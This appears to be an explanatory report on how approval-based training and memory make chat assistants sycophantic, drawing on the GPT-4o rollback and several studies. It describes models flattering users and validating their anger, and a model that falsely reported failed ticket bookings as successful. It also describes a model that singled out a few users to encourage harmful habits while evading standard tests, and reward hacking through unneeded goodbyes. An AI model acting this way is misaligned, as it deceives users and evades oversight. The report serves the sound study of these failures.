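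The account doesn't give the weights of the signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs reward has a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, although the main reward is still higher for the honest one.

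Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions in live use, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check because it counted thumbs clicks, the same kind of approval that training had rewarded.

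The update reached all users on 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. These changes did not include removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from training.

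### Why approval can favour agreement

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the incident how much the thumbs data contributed. Experiments have tested parts of the mechanism separately, starting with whether people prefer flattering answers.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average.

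The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got the endorsing model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. People who got endorsing answers were also 13% more likely to say they would come back, in the two experiments that compared this under an AI label alone.

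Cheng and colleagues had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. They also didn't train a model on the ratings. But if users had rated these chats with a thumbs button at the end, the endorsing model would probably have scored higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what training does with such a preference. If a developer maximises a reward while keeping the model near its starting point, the ideal result has the same form as Misra and colleagues' ideal model for edits, with the reward replacing the negative edit cost. Reaching that result multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward is 0.5 higher for agreeing than for correcting the user.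 With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, which raises the rate of agreement to 65%. A model that almost never agreed before training would change much less.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement with the user's mistake increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

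They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, since that person may hold the false belief. Thumbs ratings in a chat product always come from the person who wrote the question, but nobody has tested the conjecture.

Models can also learn sycophancy without human ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. When the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

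The study suggests that a model would still be fairly sycophantic if its developer removed all user feedback. It doesn't show that thumbs data is harmless, because none of these models learned from live users, and larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers.

### Training on simulated and real approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when they were told about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. This goes further than the polite thanks for failed tasks in Kongsilp's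 simulations, because the model gained approval by making a false report.

In another task, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. When all of them rewarded it, the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward it, and the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

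Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

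The researchers set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what a model can learn from such ratings but not how often real users would give them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI chatbot would add a heart, or "love" reaction, to an answer. Users did so for about one answer in a thousand. The researchers combined this reward model with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They compared three versions in live use, each on at least a million prompts.

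| Weight of the love reward | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The model also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, which earned it the extra hearts. In another case of reward hacking, the version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in every message, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

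The trial by Han and colleagues is good evidence that training on approval can make a model more pleasing and less helpful, but it did not measure whether the model agreed with more false claims.

### Agreement through personal memory

An assistant can also become more agreeable towards one user without any change to its weights, because its memory or the earlier conversation puts that person's beliefs in the prompt. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

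For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 students, with an average of 90 requests each. They then asked five models for advice on ten situations adapted from the same Reddit forum, where readers had blamed the poster in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's past chats, or with a short profile that a language model had extracted from those chats.

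| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past chats, percentage points | Change with memory profile, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect is also unrelated to the user, since machine-written conversations of the same length on unrelated subjects raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

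Newer work tests memory software with questions that have an accepted answer. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then measured how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the user's mistake. On moral questions with a strong consensus, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it saw the full conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the memory systems raised the rate only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

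The main cause seems to be that the software reduces a conversation to a few short notes, which can keep the user's claim but omit the assistant's correction. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate for one memory system fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by also storing the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange.

Even one remembered belief can change a factual answer. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a user's wrong belief before each question, such as the idea, learned at school, that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. But switching memory off doesn't remove sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models and reports that about 30% of answers still failed without memory. The automatic judge could see the memories even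 when the model couldn't, so it may have counted some coincidental agreement as failures.

Users can delete a bad memory if the product allows it, but a user who still holds the mistaken belief has no reason to.

### Why translation edits are easier to check

A reviewer who knows both languages can check a translator's edit against the source text. If the edit wrongly changes "no significant differences" to "significant differences", the reviewer can see the error without knowing whether the medical treatment works. Reviewers do miss such errors, but the source text gives them the evidence to catch them.

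A false correction from a chat user, such as "No, you can see the Great Wall from space", looks the same as a valid one. The user supplies no source, so the reviewer has to find outside evidence. When a user asks for personal advice about a quarrel, there may be no such evidence to find, because the user has described only one side. The user may also have a stake in the answer, unlike a translator who changes *dicker* to *dichter* to describe a dense forest.

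The difference isn't absolute. No source text can settle whether "es war" is better than "es handelte sich um", and a programmer's correction can be checked by running the code. How far a correction can be trusted depends on whether someone other than the user can test it. If no one else can, agreement between users is weak evidence too, because many people can share a misconception.

### A test with right and wrong corrections

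A system should accept right corrections and resist wrong ones, so a test needs two rates:

acceptance = right corrections that the system adopts / all right corrections

resistance = wrong corrections that the system rejects / all wrong corrections

A system can maximise acceptance by always giving in, or resistance by never giving in. Suppose users send 1,000 corrections, of which 300 are right. A system that always gives in ends up with 700 wrong answers, and one that never gives in ends up with 300. A system that accepts 80% of the right corrections and resists 90% of the wrong ones ends up with 60 + 70 = 130. Comparing the two rates before and after an update also shows what the system learned from its users. If acceptance rises and resistance falls by the same amount, the system has mainly learned to give in.

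Many benchmarks make it hard to tell sycophancy from justified correction. SycEval, from 2025, challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. It separates changes from wrong to right from changes from right to wrong, but calls both sycophancy. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), its overall rate was about 58%, and most of the changes it counted were from wrong to right.

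*FIGS* (2026) reports a repeat of the SycEval test in which an automatic grader flagged 40 answers, 9 of which were valid corrections. Depending on the grader, the number of flags for the same answers ranged from 40 to 93. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user asked a question instead of making an assertion.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests resistance by giving models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with a question containing the claim that it is wrong. Models still confirmed between 46.5% (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 98.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) of the solutions. GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed 76.0% but solved only 64.5% of the problems itself. A model that approved every solution would score 100%, so developers should read these figures alongside the benchmark's separate measure of error detection.

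*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) separates a user's bare assertion from evidence in the prompt. It counts giving in to the assertion as sycophancy and keeping the old answer despite the evidence as stubbornness. But the evidence is deliberately false, so the test measures whether a model follows a supplied text rather than whether it reaches the truth. The test also leaves out cases where the model's first answer was wrong, which is when a user's correction is most useful.

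Bensal and colleagues tested both correct and incorrect stored user beliefs. When the belief was correct, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of cases on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science questions. The memory systems helped in these cases through the same mechanism that spread incorrect beliefs, so turning memory off would remove both the benefit and the harm.

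Xiang and colleagues also test whether a model applies a user's preferences only where they are relevant. The model should ignore them when answering a factual question, but use them when recommending a film. It should also detect when a preference has changed, and not apply a user's taste for short texts to a team report that needs detail.

### Keeping user feedback useful

User feedback is still worth keeping despite these risks, because a complaint can be a good reason to check an answer even when it would be a poor reward. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment showed that complaints help a model repair errors it would otherwise miss. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

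One safeguard is a separate reward for accuracy. Han and colleagues' trial suggests that this isn't enough if the developer adds the rewards together, because enough predicted hearts can make up for a less helpful answer. They proposed counting the love reward only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but did not test this.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 20%. They proved that this type of correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy. They did not test it in training, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy. The penalty also requires the developer to know when the user is wrong,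 which is hard to tell in a chat.

Another safeguard is to wait for the outcome before collecting feedback. A traveller may give a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation, but not after arriving at the airport without a ticket. Cheng and colleagues recommend training for long-term outcomes, though none of these experiments did so. A company can easily record whether a user returns, but people were more likely to want to return to the model that flattered them. It would be better to measure whether the ticket was valid or the quarrel ended, though a company usually can't observe whether the quarrel ended.

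Sycophancy tests before release would have filled an obvious gap in OpenAI's process. But Williams and colleagues found that their harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the scores didn't change. Adding safety data improved some scores without stopping the harmful behaviour. A developer therefore also needs to test the model on conversations like those in the training data, including ones with unusually dependent users, and to repeat the tests with memory switched on.
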